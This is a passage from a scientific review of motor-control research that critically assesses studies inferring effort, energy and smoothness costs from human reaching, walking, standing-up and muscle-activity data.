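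Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the way Berret's group normalised the weights exaggerated the role of work. This is not convincing as a complete explanation, because Berret's group fixed the weight on joint acceleration at 1 and let the others take any value from zero upwards, so work could always have received a small weight. Mehrdad and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that when a model misses by 15° on average, many mixtures of costs may fit equally badly, so choosing one over another means little. The same objection applies to an error of 12.5°, which at the shoulder of a straight 60-centimetre arm moves the hand by 13 centimetres.

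Both analyses indicate that people keep joint acceleration low, but their results differ on absolute work. A fairer comparison would fit models with fixed and changing weights to four of the postures, using the same candidate costs (including jerk) and the same error measure, then test whether adding work improves the prediction for the fifth.

### Torques between the joints

When a body segment moves, it exerts interaction torque on other joints. A person can either move with the help of this torque or use muscles to cancel it. A cost on joint smoothness doesn't depend on interaction torque, whereas a cost on torque or work is lower when interaction torque replaces some of the muscle torque.

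Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016), in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, used this difference to look for effort terms. Ten people each made 90 reaches to a horizontal surface just below chest height, choosing where to touch it. They moved at slow, natural and fast speeds, with and without a load of 0.4 to 0.8 kilograms on the forearm. The arm model had three rotations at the shoulder and one at the elbow. The candidate costs were squared joint jerk (kinematic), absolute work (energetic) and squared torque change (dynamic).

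The landing points alone help identify the cost. People stopped at 76.3% of their maximum forward distance in slow reaches without a load, and at 71.3% in fast reaches with one. Speed and load both had statistically significant effects. Joint jerk can't explain this, because neither a heavier forearm nor a shorter duration changes which path has the least jerk. But the shift is small, about 3 centimetres for someone who can reach 60 centimetres forward.

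Vu and colleagues fitted a composite of the three costs to each person and measured the largest distance between the predicted and recorded fingertip paths. This distance averaged 5.5 centimetres for the composite, 6.2 for the kinematic cost, 11.4 for the dynamic cost and 15.5 for the energetic cost. The difference between the composite and the kinematic cost was not significant. Effort terms alone therefore predicted hand paths poorly, and adding them to a smoothness term barely improved the predictions.

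The researchers then compared interaction torques using an index that is positive when interaction torque mostly assists the movement and negative when it mostly opposes it. The recorded reaches had an average index between 0.51 and 0.95, depending on speed and load. The composite cost's predictions of the index were off by 0.18 on average. The kinematic cost's predictions were off by 1.49, often because they had interaction torque opposing the movement when it actually helped.

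The researchers computed the torques from the positions by inverse dynamics, so the positions already contained the evidence, but it had very little influence on an error measured in centimetres. The case for the composite is stronger because the fitting procedure used only joint angles, not the index. But the test used the same reaches, and the index depends on accelerations and on the assumed masses, which makes it more sensitive to mistakes in both.

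The composite has two more free weights per person than the kinematic cost, which makes it easier to fit to the data. Vu and colleagues allowed for this with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for the better model. For the landing points, the kinematic cost scored 27.0 and the composite 26.6, but their formula applies only half the usual penalty. With the full penalty, the scores are 28.0 and 29.6, which slightly favours the kinematic cost. For interaction torque, the full-penalty scores are 7.7 and −12.2, which strongly favours the composite.

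The kinematic term still made up 67% of the composite cost, compared with 16% for work and 17% for torque change. The results give good reason to think that people's reaches depend on some quantity related to torque, but they don't identify which one, because the researchers tested each cost alone and all three together but never left out just work or just torque change. They also note that a smoothness cost combined with a penalty for inaccurate endpoints might behave like their composite, because larger commands produce more noise.

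### A different mixture for every reach

If a fitted cost describes a person's preferences, its weights should stay roughly the same from one reach to the next. This can be checked in *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr, 2018), which fitted the weights separately for each reach. Fifteen people reached from 12 starting postures to nine targets on a vertical board, and the researchers averaged their movements into one trajectory for each of the 108 combinations. The candidate costs were hand jerk, joint jerk, torque change, absolute work and the geodesic cost.

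The composite cost predicted the hand's path significantly better than any single cost. For joint angles, it was significantly better than joint jerk only after the researchers left out one of the nine targets. The comparison stretches and compresses time to align the predicted and recorded movements, so predicting the wrong moments for the reach to speed up and slow down has little effect on the result.

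The mixture of costs varied with shoulder posture. Kinematic costs had the larger share in reaches that began with the arm low. The shares of torque change and work increased when the arm started higher or was turned further from the side towards the front. Oguz and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that depends on how uncomfortable the reach is. People may well give more weight to effort when a posture is tiring.

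The changing mixture is weak evidence that people change how much they mind effort, because the scaling of the costs could also explain it. Before each fit, the researchers multiplied every candidate cost by a factor that depended on the start and end of that reach. Suppose a person always gives torque change a weight of 6. If the scaling factor is 2 for one reach and 3 for another, the fitted weights come out as 3 and 2, although the person's preferences are the same. A fit with one set of factors for all 108 reaches would show how much of the trend remains.

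### Jumping and standing up

Whole-body movements involve larger forces, which should make effort easier to detect. Berret and colleagues cite an older analysis of walking that found evidence for both joint acceleration and mechanical energy, the same pair as in their own study. They expect the weight on energy to fall when a person tries to jump as high as possible, but they expect smoothness to still matter because it protects the joints.

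A maximal jump would be a poor way to measure such a change. Raising a 70-kilogram body one more centimetre takes about 7 joules of work. If the person values that centimetre at more than 7 joules of effort, the best choice is to jump as high as the muscles allow, whether they value it at 8 joules or 80. The height of the jump therefore gives only an upper limit on the effort weight. How the person bends and extends the legs could reveal more, but near the limits of strength there are few ways to reach the same height.

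Standing up from a seat leaves more room for choice. In *Learning Personalised Human Sit-to-Stand Motion Strategies via Inverse Musculoskeletal Optimal Control*, Gordon, Christou and colleagues recorded four people rising from a bench on a treadmill. The treadmill stayed still in one condition, and in the other it had an even chance of jerking briefly during the movement to simulate a slip. The researchers compared only the undisturbed movements, so any difference came from expecting a slip, not from the slip itself. Each person contributed five movements per condition.

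The model was two-dimensional, with joints at the back, hip, knee and ankle. Its cost had six terms: effort (the cubed controls divided by the distance the body's centre of mass travelled), stability, and the load on each of the four joints. The weights on these terms add up to 1. The table gives two of the six weights for the three people whose weights the researchers report.

| Person | Effort, no slips expected | Effort, slips expected | Stability, no slips expected | Stability, slips expected |
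|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.293 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.131 | 0 | 0.209 |

Two people gave stability much more weight when they expected a slip. The effort weight fell slightly in two people and rose in one, whose weight on hip load fell from 0.217 to 0. Effort and hip load both tend to increase with hip torque, so the fit may have moved weight from one to the other without any change in what the person wanted.

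In a preliminary test, the researchers simulated noise-free movements from eight random sets of weights and recovered the effort weight with an average error of 0.016. Only the first person's change is clearly larger than this error, and real recordings are harder to fit than noise-free simulations. The tracking errors for the three people ranged from 0.134 to 0.260, or about 8° to 15° if the figures are in radians. The researchers did not test the fitted weights on new movements, such as rising from a lower bench.

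Although Gordon and colleagues call their model musculoskeletal, its actuators turn the joints directly and don't represent individual muscles. The effort term would therefore leave out any co-contraction people use to stiffen their legs when they expect to slip.

### Sharing force among muscles after a stroke

Motion alone doesn't show how a person distributes force among the muscles. In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) therefore started from muscle forces that an earlier study had estimated using electromyography, which records muscles' electrical activity. They looked for the cost that would make those forces optimal, given the joint torques.

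The data came from two men whose strokes had weakened the right side of the body. One was 79 and had recovered fairly well. The other was 62 and had severe spasticity, a condition in which muscles resist being stretched quickly. Both walked on a treadmill at about half a metre per second. For each leg, the researchers had data from ten strides, with estimated forces for 34 or 35 muscles. They fitted weights for 15 candidate costs, most based on muscle force, activation or stress, along with one for muscle power and one for metabolic energy.

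In the less affected legs, the fitted costs depended mainly on muscle activation. The maximum activation of any muscle had a weight of 0.94 in the older man, and the root-mean-square activation had a weight of 0.47 in the younger man. In the affected legs, muscle power had the largest weight, at 0.56 and 0.90. The weight on metabolic energy never exceeded 0.1.

The table gives the typical error in the predicted muscle forces, in newtons.

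| Leg | Cost fitted to this leg | Best single candidate | Cost fitted to the other man's leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older man, less affected | 178 | 187 | 184 |
| Younger man, less affected | 205 | 208 | 216 |
| Older man, affected | 213 | 236 | 283 |
| Younger man, affected | 165 | 181 | 257 |

The fits used all ten strides, so the last column is the only test on new data. The costs transfer almost without loss between the less affected legs, but a single activation cost does nearly as well there as the full mixture. They transfer badly between the affected legs, where the younger man's cost predicts the older man's leg worse than most of the individual candidate costs do.

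A cost can receive a large weight by correcting the errors of the other terms, even if it does not describe behaviour well by itself. For the older man's affected leg, muscle power received more than half of the total weight, but on its own it gave an error of 303 newtons, one of the worst results for that leg. The maximum muscle force was the best single candidate, with an error of 236 newtons, but received a weight of 0.01.

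The study's ground-truth forces came from a model that earlier researchers had calibrated to match the joint torques, so an error in that model could look like an unusual preference. With only two participants, the study also cannot show whether affected legs generally follow a power cost or whether these two happened to.

Bečanović and colleagues suggest that muscle power matters in the affected legs because spasticity depends on how fast a muscle shortens or lengthens, and muscle power is the only one of the 15 costs that explicitly includes that speed. If they are right, the fitted weight describes a reflex that the men could not control, and is weak evidence of how much they minded the effort of walking.

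## Measurements of energy use and muscle activity

Opposing muscles can produce the same net torque with very different amounts of effort. Suppose a person needs 10 newton-metres at the elbow to hold up a bag. The flexors can supply all 10 while the extensors rest, or they can supply 20 while the extensors oppose them with 10. The elbow behaves the same in both cases. If effort is the sum of squared muscle torques, it is 10² + 0² = 100 in the first case and 20² + 10² = 500 in the second.

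Suppose a motion requires the flexors to pull with 10 more than the extensors. If the extensors pull with e, the flexors must pull with 10 + e, and the effort is (10 + e)² + e². The effort is therefore at least 100, with an upper limit that depends only on muscle strength. In a model with one motor per joint, like the one that Gordon and colleagues fitted to people standing up, the calculated effort is always this minimum.

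Real muscles show the same ambiguity. *Muscle agonist–antagonist interactions in an experimental joint model* reports that substantially different stimulation of opposing muscles can move a joint along identical paths. *Behavioral and physiological correlates of kinetically tracking a chaotic target* (2020) explains that people co-contract these muscles because it stiffens the joint without turning it. An experimenter could detect the stiffness by pushing the arm and seeing how far it gives, but a record of an undisturbed movement includes no such push. People can also control co-contraction separately from the activity that turns the joint. In *Independent control of cocontraction and reciprocal activity during goal-directed reaching* (2020), participants steered a cursor with their muscle activity and could reach one target only by co-contracting the shoulder muscles.

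### Holding still

Holding a bag in place uses energy without doing mechanical work because the molecular motors in the muscle keep splitting ATP, the cell's fuel, to maintain the force. According to *Force and kinetics of fast and slow muscle myosin* (2024), fast muscle uses energy about five times as quickly as slow muscle when holding a steady force, although it pulls at most 1.5 times as hard. The same posture and torque can therefore require different amounts of energy, depending on which fibres produce the force.

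Muralidhar, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic cost for isometric force scales nonlinearly*, measured how the energy used to hold a position rises with torque. Eight men alternated between standing and holding a squat for six to seven minutes at a time. Torque raised to the power 1.64 best described their energy use. Doubling the torque therefore multiplies energy use by about 3.1, compared with two if energy use were proportional to torque and four if it were proportional to torque squared. With this exponent, the co-contracting elbow above would use 4.1 times as much energy as the relaxed one, instead of five times.

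The exact exponent is uncertain. The torques at the ankle, knee and hip rose and fell together, so the researchers could not tell how much each joint contributed. The best exponent ranged from 1.5 to 1.8, depending on how they weighted the joints.

They also asked people to produce a target force with two hands or two legs whose contributions counted unequally. If the left hand counts for 60% and the right for 40%, the simplest version of their model predicts that the left hand will push 1.9 times as hard as the right with an exponent of 1.64, and 1.5 times as hard with squared torque. The exponent that best fitted people's behaviour was 1.63 for the arms and 1.41 for the legs, although 1.64 fitted the legs almost as well.

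Holding a limb still takes energy but involves no mechanical work, so absolute work cannot be a complete measure of energy, and something close to squared torque fits better. Berret and colleagues found the reverse in reaches to a bar, where absolute work described the hand's path well and squared torque did worst. Either people do not minimise energy in at least one of these tasks, or neither formula is a good substitute for it.

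### What the instruments record

Breath analysis measures the energy use of the whole body through a mouthpiece or mask. Even after researchers subtract the resting rate, the energy used to move an arm is hard to detect. In the cyclic reaching experiment of Wong and colleagues, sitting quietly took 98.6 watts, and the slowest reaching added only 5.3 watts.

Because the method is slow, it also limits how much data a study can collect. In *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* (2024), eight people reached at six speeds with each of four masses at the hand. Each combination took five minutes and about 200 reaches, and the researchers analysed the last three minutes. Two hours of reaching gave 24 energy values per person.

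When discomfort or anxiety makes a person breathe too hard, they expel carbon dioxide stored in the body, and the standard equation then miscalculates their energy use. Huang and Ahmed (2014), in *Older adults learn less, but still reduce metabolic cost, during motor adaptation*, excluded the metabolic data of 4 of their 11 older participants and 1 of their 15 younger ones for this reason.

Electromyography (EMG) is much faster than measuring energy use. Researchers divide the signal from electrodes on the skin by a reference, such as the signal during the muscle's strongest contraction. To estimate co-contraction, they often take the smaller of the two resulting values for an opposing pair of muscles at each instant. If the biceps is at 0.5 of its reference and the triceps at 0.2, the index is 0.2. The index does not measure how much torque the muscles cancel, because 0.2 of one muscle's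 reference may produce more torque than 0.2 of the other's.

| Method | What it measures | Time resolution | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture with inverse dynamics | Net joint torque | About 10 milliseconds before filtering | Misses co-contraction; requires body masses and outside forces |
| Breath analysis | Energy use of the whole body | Readings every breath or every 15 seconds; reliable averages take 2–3 minutes | Requires steady, moderate activity; does not separate muscles |
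| Surface EMG | Electrical activity of muscles near the electrodes | 1–2 thousand samples a second; roughly 10–20 milliseconds after smoothing | Does not give force; misses deep muscles and those without electrodes |
| Heat sensors on isolated muscle | Heat from one animal muscle | Within a contraction | Conditions differ from those in a moving person |

### Cyclic reaching at constant power

Wong and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the energy used to change force quickly from the energy used to do mechanical work. Ten people swung both arms from side to side at the shoulder while a robotic exoskeleton supported the arms against gravity. When the arms swing with amplitude A at f cycles per second, their speed is proportional to Af and the shoulder torque to Af², so mechanical power is proportional to A²f³. To keep power constant, the researchers reduced the amplitude in proportion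 to f^(−3/2), from 12.5° at 0.58 cycles per second to 3.5° at 1.36.

Torque then grows as f^(1/2), and its peak rate of change as f^(3/2). If the energy used per cycle is proportional to that peak rate, the energy used per second grows as f^(5/2). The table compares this force-rate cost with others over the range of the experiment.

| Candidate cost per second | Growth with frequency | Predicted increase from 0.58 to 1.36 cycles per second |
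|---|---|---|
| Mechanical work | None | 1 time |
| Squared torque | f | 2.3 times |
| Force rate | f^(5/2) | 8.4 times |
| Squared torque change | f³ | 12.9 times |

As the frequency rose, the measured mechanical power stayed at about 1.2 watts, while net metabolic power rose 3.6-fold, from 5.3 to 19.0 watts. No mixture of work and squared torque can produce so large an increase, but work combined with either of the costs on changing force can. Springy tendons do not explain the increase either, because the researchers estimated that stored elastic energy would have reduced the muscles' own work at higher frequencies.

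Wong and colleagues assumed that each joule of work requires 4.2 joules of metabolic energy, which put the energy used for work at about 5 watts in every condition. They attributed the rest to the force rate, whose share rose from about 6% at the lowest frequency to 74% at the highest. The 6% is sensitive to small errors because it depends on the difference between two similar numbers. The curve fitted to the measurements has a constant of 3.9 watts instead of 5, which would make the shares about 26% and 79%, so the force rate would still account for most of the energy at high frequencies.

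The experiment gives strong evidence that energy use depends on how fast force changes, but not strong evidence about which formula describes that dependence. If the force-rate cost and squared torque change are each added to a constant and fitted to the averages at the lowest and highest frequencies, the two curves differ by at most about 0.6 watts in between. That is less than the standard deviation between people, which was 2.7 watts at the lowest frequency and 6.0 watts at the highest.

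Some of the energy that Wong and colleagues attribute to changing force may have gone into co-contraction. EMG amplitude rose faster with frequency than torque did, which they expected because a muscle needs more activation to produce force in short bursts. But their co-contraction index also rose with frequency, and the calculated torques leave out any forces from opposing muscles that cancelled out. They acknowledge that they did not measure individual muscle forces and cannot exclude other physiological causes.

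The force-rate coefficient also predicted energy use reasonably well in a second group of ten people, who moved at somewhat different amplitudes. Two of them had taken part in the first experiment. The fitted cost function predicts smooth single reaches, as minimum variance does, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the energy of a single reach. At the highest frequency, each swing in one direction used about 3.5 joules per arm, averaged over hundreds of swings.

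### Brief silences in opposing muscles

*The Inactivation Principle* (2008) shows that a person who minimises absolute work in a fast movement should briefly switch off both opposing muscle groups at a joint near peak speed. EMG can test this prediction, which breath analysis is far too slow to check.

A simplified version of the argument uses one joint that turns at speed y under a muscle torque u. Absolute work accumulates at the rate y|u|. Add a smooth penalty βu², and let λ be how much one more unit of torque would help the person to arrive on time. At each moment, the best torque minimises

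y|u| + βu² − λu

When λ lies between −y and y, the work penalty for even the smallest torque exceeds its benefit, so the best torque is exactly zero. During a reach, λ is positive while the arm speeds up and falls to negative values as it brakes. The muscles should be silent for the time λ takes to fall from y to −y. Without the work term, the best torque would be λ/2β, which is zero only at the instant λ crosses zero.

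Berret's group proved the result for more general costs and for separate flexor and extensor muscles. They also proved a converse, under mild conditions. If people move optimally and their muscles become completely inactive in this way, the cost must have a kink at zero torque, as absolute work does. Squared torque, torque change and endpoint variance have no such kink.

In fast upward swings of a straight arm, lasting about 0.36 seconds, the recorded shoulder and elbow muscles were all inactive for about 30 milliseconds. This inactivity was clear in 85% of upward trials and less clear in downward ones. It occurred slightly after peak speed on the way up and slightly before it on the way down, as the model predicts. EMG is needed to identify the inactivity because opposing muscles that pull equally hard would also produce zero net torque.

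The muscle silence is evidence for a work-like cost, but EMG cannot establish that activity is exactly zero. Suppose a person minimises squared torque in a horizontal swing lasting 0.36 seconds. The torque falls linearly from its positive peak to its negative peak, and its magnitude stays below 8% of the peak for about 29 milliseconds. If the recording cannot detect activity that weak, the muscles appear silent for as long as they did in the experiment. The theory also predicts low activity instead of silence in muscles that respond slowly, so a failure to find silence would not clearly refute it.

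Even a true silence in the muscles would not prove that people minimise work. A cost on the absolute value of torque also has a kink at zero, though unlike a cost on work, it penalises holding still. Berret's group discuss two other explanations. The nervous system might switch muscles on and off without minimising anything. The equilibrium-point hypothesis, in which the brain sets the positions at which muscles become active, also predicts moments of low activity in all muscles, but near reversals of direction in rhythmic movements rather than near peak speed.

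Later experiments examined a related sign of economy, a drop in the activity of the muscles that hold the arm up. In *Reoptimization of single-joint motor patterns to non-Earth gravity torques* (2023), people began downward movements by relaxing these muscles. When an exoskeleton imitated zero or reversed gravity, the relaxation disappeared and the opposing muscles started the movement. *Comparing arm to whole-body motor control disambiguates age-related deterioration from compensation* (2026) found a similar drop, below the level needed to hold position, in older and younger adults, and interprets it as saving energy. But almost any cost on muscle activity favours relaxing a muscle over pulling against it, so this finding does not show that people minimise absolute work in particular.

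### Energy and co-contraction during learning

If people learn to move more economically, their energy use should fall with practice. *Reduction of Metabolic Cost during Motor Learning of Arm Reaching Dynamics* (Huang, Kram and Ahmed, 2012) tested this with 15 young adults who moved a robotic handle 20 centimetres out or back every two seconds. After 200 ordinary reaches, the robot began to push the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed. In one reach out of five, the robot instead confined the hand to a straight channel and recorded how hard the person pushed against the wall in anticipation of the sideways force.

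| Average result | Start of sideways push | After 250 reaches | After 500 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from a straight line | 8.8 cm | 1.7 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Anticipatory force | 5.4 N | 13.2 N | 15.3 N |
| Net metabolic power per kilogram | 0.54 W | 0.50 W | 0.43 W |

Energy use fell by 20% overall, but the drop did not track changes in muscle activity. During the first 250 reaches, co-contraction at the shoulder and activity in several muscles fell, but the 8% drop in energy use was not statistically significant. Over the next 250, energy use fell by a further 14%, but the researchers found no significant change in the activity of any muscle they recorded. The hand's path barely changed, and people were pushing harder against the robot. An observer who computed torques from the motion and the robot's force would therefore have missed the drop in energy use.

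Huang and colleagues suggest that the later drop could be explained by muscles without electrodes, finer changes in muscle activity or more efficient processing in the brain. The EMG evidence is limited because it covers only six muscles in seven of the 15 people, and only during the outward reaches.

People may also have used less energy simply because they became comfortable with the equipment. Their net power fell by about 0.10 watts per kilogram during the first block of ordinary reaches, almost as much as the 0.11 it fell while they learned to resist the push. The later drop is harder to explain by familiarity because it was measured between the ends of two similar blocks. Energy use in ordinary reaching also did not differ significantly between the end of the session and the period before the push began.

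Huang and Ahmed repeated the task with older adults (average age 74). The older adults co-contracted more than the younger group and cancelled less of the sideways push, 65% compared with the younger group's 84%, but their energy use also fell toward the end of practice. *Learning vs. minding* (2023) reanalyses these reaches to examine how subjective costs can hide learning. A person who cancels only 65% of the push may not have learned its full strength, or may know it and prefer to drift slightly off course rather than push harder.

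Co-contracting early in learning uses energy but may save it later. Heald, Franklin and Wolpert (2018), in *Increasing muscle co-contraction speeds up internal model acquisition during dynamic motor learning*, found that people learn new forces faster when they co-contract more. A cost function fitted only to the early reaches would make someone who does this look indifferent to effort.

### Energy estimated from muscle models

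The energy used in a single reach has to be estimated with a muscle model, and these models often disagree with measurements. When Wong and colleagues applied a standard OpenSim model to their cyclic reaching task, it predicted 33 watts at the lowest frequency and 47 at the highest, only a 1.4-fold increase. It overestimated energy use by a factor of up to 6.2.

Other models underestimate energy use. Konno, Lichtwark and Dick (2025), in *Using physiologically based models to predict in vivo skeletal muscle energetics*, built one from heat measurements on isolated mouse muscle, adjusted for human body temperature. They tested it on experiments in which people pushed with the knee or ankle at a fixed angle. The model reproduced how energy use changed with the rhythm of pushing, the fraction of each cycle spent pushing, and muscle length, but its estimates were usually too low. For walking,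 they cite earlier models whose estimates ranged from 2.45 to 7.15 joules per kilogram per metre, compared with a measured value of 3.35.

Konno and colleagues avoided a separate force-rate term fitted to people's oxygen use, because such a fit may not apply to other movements. In their model, rapid pushing uses more energy because it changes how active the muscle is and how fast its fibres shorten. The fibres can shorten even when the joint is fixed, because the tendon stretches. These changes account for only part of the extra energy use, and the calcium pumping that Wong and colleagues propose could contribute to the rest.

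Experiments on isolated muscle support that mechanism. *Metabolic Cost of Activation and Mechanical Efficiency of Mouse Soleus Muscle* (2019) found that activating the muscle took substantial energy, whether the muscle was shortening or lengthening. In *Validation of the energetics of a Huxley muscle–tendon complex model*, Lemaire, Kistemaker and colleagues (2025) used separate terms for the energy used by calcium pumping and by the molecular motors, and compared the model with data from nine mouse muscles.

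Even a perfect energy formula would depend on the assumed activity of each muscle. *Dissecting the Metabolic Costs of Uphill and Downhill Walking* (2026) estimates this activity for 80 muscle–tendon units by minimising the sum of squared controls. This method includes no more co-contraction than the movement requires, so it underestimates the energy used by a person who co-contracts more to stiffen their legs. The study also simulates one stride per trial, whereas *Natural variability can increase human walking metabolic costs* (2025) argues that variation in people's walking can itself increase energy use.

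An error in the energy model can also change what an observer infers about preferences other than effort. The OpenSim model's estimates for cyclic reaching were about 28 watts too high, or 14 watts per arm, at both the lowest and the highest frequency. For a single reach of fixed duration, a constant excess would not affect which movement is best. But if people choose their own duration, it would add a penalty of 14 joules for every second of movement. That is more than half of the 25 joules per second that Wong and colleagues add to explain why people do not reach more slowly. An observer using the OpenSim model could therefore mistake much of a person's impatience for a wish to save energy.

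## Experiments that change the cost of a movement or offer a choice

People normally walk at close to the step frequency that uses the least energy. They may be trying to save energy, but a habit or a wish to stay stable could lead to the same frequency. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the physics of walking so that a different frequency uses the least energy. People should then change their step frequency if they are saving energy, but not if they are following a habit.

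The other approach is to offer a choice between two movements and adjust one until the person has no preference. This indifference point measures how much of one kind of effort the person treats as equivalent to a given amount of another kind, or of time.

### Moving the cheapest way to walk

In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) put motorised exoskeletons on the knees of nine people. The motors resisted knee motion with a torque that depended on step frequency. In one setting, resistance was greatest at high step frequencies, so the frequency that used the least energy was lower than usual. In the other, resistance was greatest at low step frequencies, so the frequency that used the least energy was higher than usual. Each person tried the two settings on separate days, on a treadmill moving at 1.25 metres per second.

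For the first 12 minutes, people kept to their usual 1.8 steps per second, although a small change would have saved energy. The researchers then had them try a wide range of step frequencies for 15 minutes, partly to a metronome. When people could choose freely again, they moved towards the new optimum at once. They ended up 5.7% below their usual frequency in the first setting and 6.9% above it in the second. Breath measurements showed that these changes reduced energy use by 8.1% and 4.0%.

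The metronome held people at a step frequency where the exoskeleton resisted them less. When the metronome stopped, they returned within seconds to a frequency with more resistance, where they used less energy in total, so they were not simply avoiding the resistance. Alaa Ahmed, a neuroscientist at the University of Colorado, told the journalist Meghan Rosen that the result was direct evidence that people choose to walk in a way that reduces their metabolic energy use.

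Selinger and colleagues are more careful, and acknowledge that no pattern of resistance can rule out every other goal. Suppose a person minimises squared muscle activation instead of energy, and this cost is also lowest at their usual step frequency. Resistance that grows with step frequency would still make them lower it. Only the size of the change can distinguish energy from a similar cost, and that size depends on how steeply the added cost rises compared with how sharply the original cost curves around its minimum. The researchers measured energy use at frequencies 5% apart, which is enough to show that people ended up near the energy minimum but not to exclude a cost whose minimum lies a few per cent away.

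Someone inferring effort from a recording of only the 12 minutes without any change would have wrongly concluded that the walkers did not mind the extra energy.

In *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019) studied what makes people start adapting by testing 36 people with the setting that penalised quick steps. A few, whose steps naturally varied more than most, found the lower-energy gait without help. Most kept their old gait until the researchers had them experience lower-energy ones. After that, people settled on the optimal gait over tens of seconds. If something later disturbed their gait, they returned to the optimum within a few steps, too quickly to be searching for it again. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) found that people also adapt the width of their steps to save energy.

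### Reaches that ignore a cheaper path

Arm movements have given the opposite result. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2010), in *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements*, had people reach between two points while holding a robot's handle. The robot applied a force that made the least-energy path substantially different from people's usual one. People still took their usual path after long exposure to this force, even when they had practised the lower-energy path.

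The same researchers tested more candidate costs in *The cost of moving optimally* (2014). They asked 49 men to reach 30 centimetres towards and away from the body in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The robot resisted the hand along the line of the reach, but resisted less if the hand's path bowed to the right. For some groups, the screen also showed the hand up to 3 centimetres to one side of its true position halfway through the reach, so that a straight movement looked curved.

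A six-muscle model of the arm predicted the best path under each cost. The predicted paths were nearly the same without the robot's force, all curving slightly to the left, but very different with it. The table shows how far to the right, in millimetres, the widest point of the path should move when the display is accurate.

| Cost | Medium force | Strong force |
|---|---|---|
| Squared muscle activation | 35 | 47 |
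| Highest muscle activation | 52 | 72 |
| Squared muscle force | 98 | 124 |
| Squared muscle torque change | 8 | 22 |
| Joint jerk | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded reaches | −0.2 | −1.5 |

Neither recorded change differs significantly from zero. For the seven men in the strong-force group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 millimetres to the left to 1 millimetre to the right, and even 1 millimetre is less than 3% of the change that squared muscle activation predicts. People did respond to the false display, however. They corrected for about 28% of the apparent curve, whether or not the robot was pushing and even when the correction took them onto a more effortful path. A cost on jerk, computed partly from the displayed motion and partly from the true motion, predicted all these changes to within about 2 millimetres.

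Kistemaker and colleagues anticipate several objections. The force was strong enough to notice, since it peaked at about 35 or 46 newtons on average and the men reported getting tired. They could change their paths, and did so when the display was false. More practice would probably not have helped, as their paths hardly changed over the last 200 reaches with the force on, and paths in the 2010 study stayed the same over hours of training.

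People may have moved their hands straight because they could see a dot on the screen and wanted it to travel in a line. *Visual feedback of hand and target location does not explain the tendency* (Zahed and Berniker, 2018) tested this with 70 people and a robot that pushed the hand sideways. One experiment hid the hand during the reach. Two others hid both the hand and the target, and people found the target by feeling for a dimple that the robot simulated. The participants' paths still resembled minimum-jerk paths more than the curved ones that a cost on torque change predicts.

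People take curved, efficient paths in some tasks. In *Sensory Agreement Guides Kinetic Energy Optimization of Arm Movements during Object Manipulation*, participants moved a virtual double pendulum (two linked rods). They found the curved paths that minimised kinetic energy, but only when they could both see and feel how the object really moved. With false or missing information, they moved in straight lines. This result shows that people can learn an efficient path, but it doesn't show that they were saving metabolic energy, because the energy of a swinging object is not the energy that muscles use.

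Kistemaker and colleagues conclude that the brain plans the hand's path first and chooses the muscle commands in a separate step, perhaps to save effort. Huang and colleagues' reaching experiments fit this idea, because people's energy use kept falling after their paths had settled. If this is right, the path of a reach between two fixed points contains no information about how much the person minds effort.

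That conclusion is too strong for reaching in general. Vu and colleagues found that a load on the forearm changes where people touch a surface when they can choose the spot. Gravity also changes the timing of vertical reaches. Kistemaker and colleagues fixed both endpoints and allowed little variation in duration, so curving the path was almost the only way to save effort. They also relied on a muscle model to find the path requiring the least effort, whereas Selinger and colleagues measured energy use directly, and the 2014 list of costs did not include metabolic energy. These weaknesses make the result less decisive about energy, but a modelling error is unlikely to explain why people ignored such a large change in the force.

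### Choosing between reaches

Morel and colleagues asked people which of two reaches took less effort. In each trial, a person made both reaches against resistance from a robot and then repeated the one that felt easier, so choosing honestly saved them work. After each choice, the computer changed the resistance of one reach by 2 newtons to make the chosen reach less attractive. The resistance eventually fluctuated around the level at which the two reaches felt equally effortful.

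In the first experiment, 17 people compared reaches of different lengths or durations. Short reaches ended with a longer wait, so that every trial took the same time and impatience could not affect the choice.

Duration strongly affected how effortful a reach felt. A reach of 1.3 to 2.0 seconds against 5 newtons felt as effortful as one of under 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. Distance had no detectable effect. If people had judged effort by mechanical work, a 12-centimetre reach against 8 newtons would have felt the same as a 20-centimetre reach against 4.8 newtons, a difference of 3.2 newtons, but the measured difference was 0.3 newtons.

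The second experiment measured how effort grows with force. Another 16 people chose between one reach and two identical reaches in a row against a different force. Morel and colleagues assumed that two identical reaches take twice as much effort as one. If effort were proportional to force, two reaches against 9 newtons should match one against 18. For the two people whose results they describe in detail, the match came at 12 and 14 newtons.

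The researchers fitted the formula

E(F) = F^α + β

where F is the resisting force and β is the effort of moving with no resistance. The average exponent α was about 2, with a 95% credible interval from 1.56 to 2.48. With α = 2 and no offset, the match for 9 newtons would be 9√2, or 12.7.

This exponent depends on the assumption that making a reach twice feels twice as effortful as making it once. If it felt only 1.8 times as effortful, perhaps because the second reach needs less preparation, the same choices would imply an exponent of about 1.7. If fatigue made the pair feel 2.5 times as effortful, the exponent would be about 2.6.

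Morel and colleagues expect metabolic energy to rise almost linearly with force and to depend on distance, so they argue that people were not judging it. Their argument from force is weaker than their argument from distance. Muralidhar and colleagues found that the energy needed to hold a squat grows as torque to the power 1.64, an exponent inside the credible interval. The first experiment gives a similar exponent, about 1.6, from the match between 5 and 9 newtons, if the long and short reaches lasted 1.65 and 0.65 seconds on average and effort is F^α times duration.

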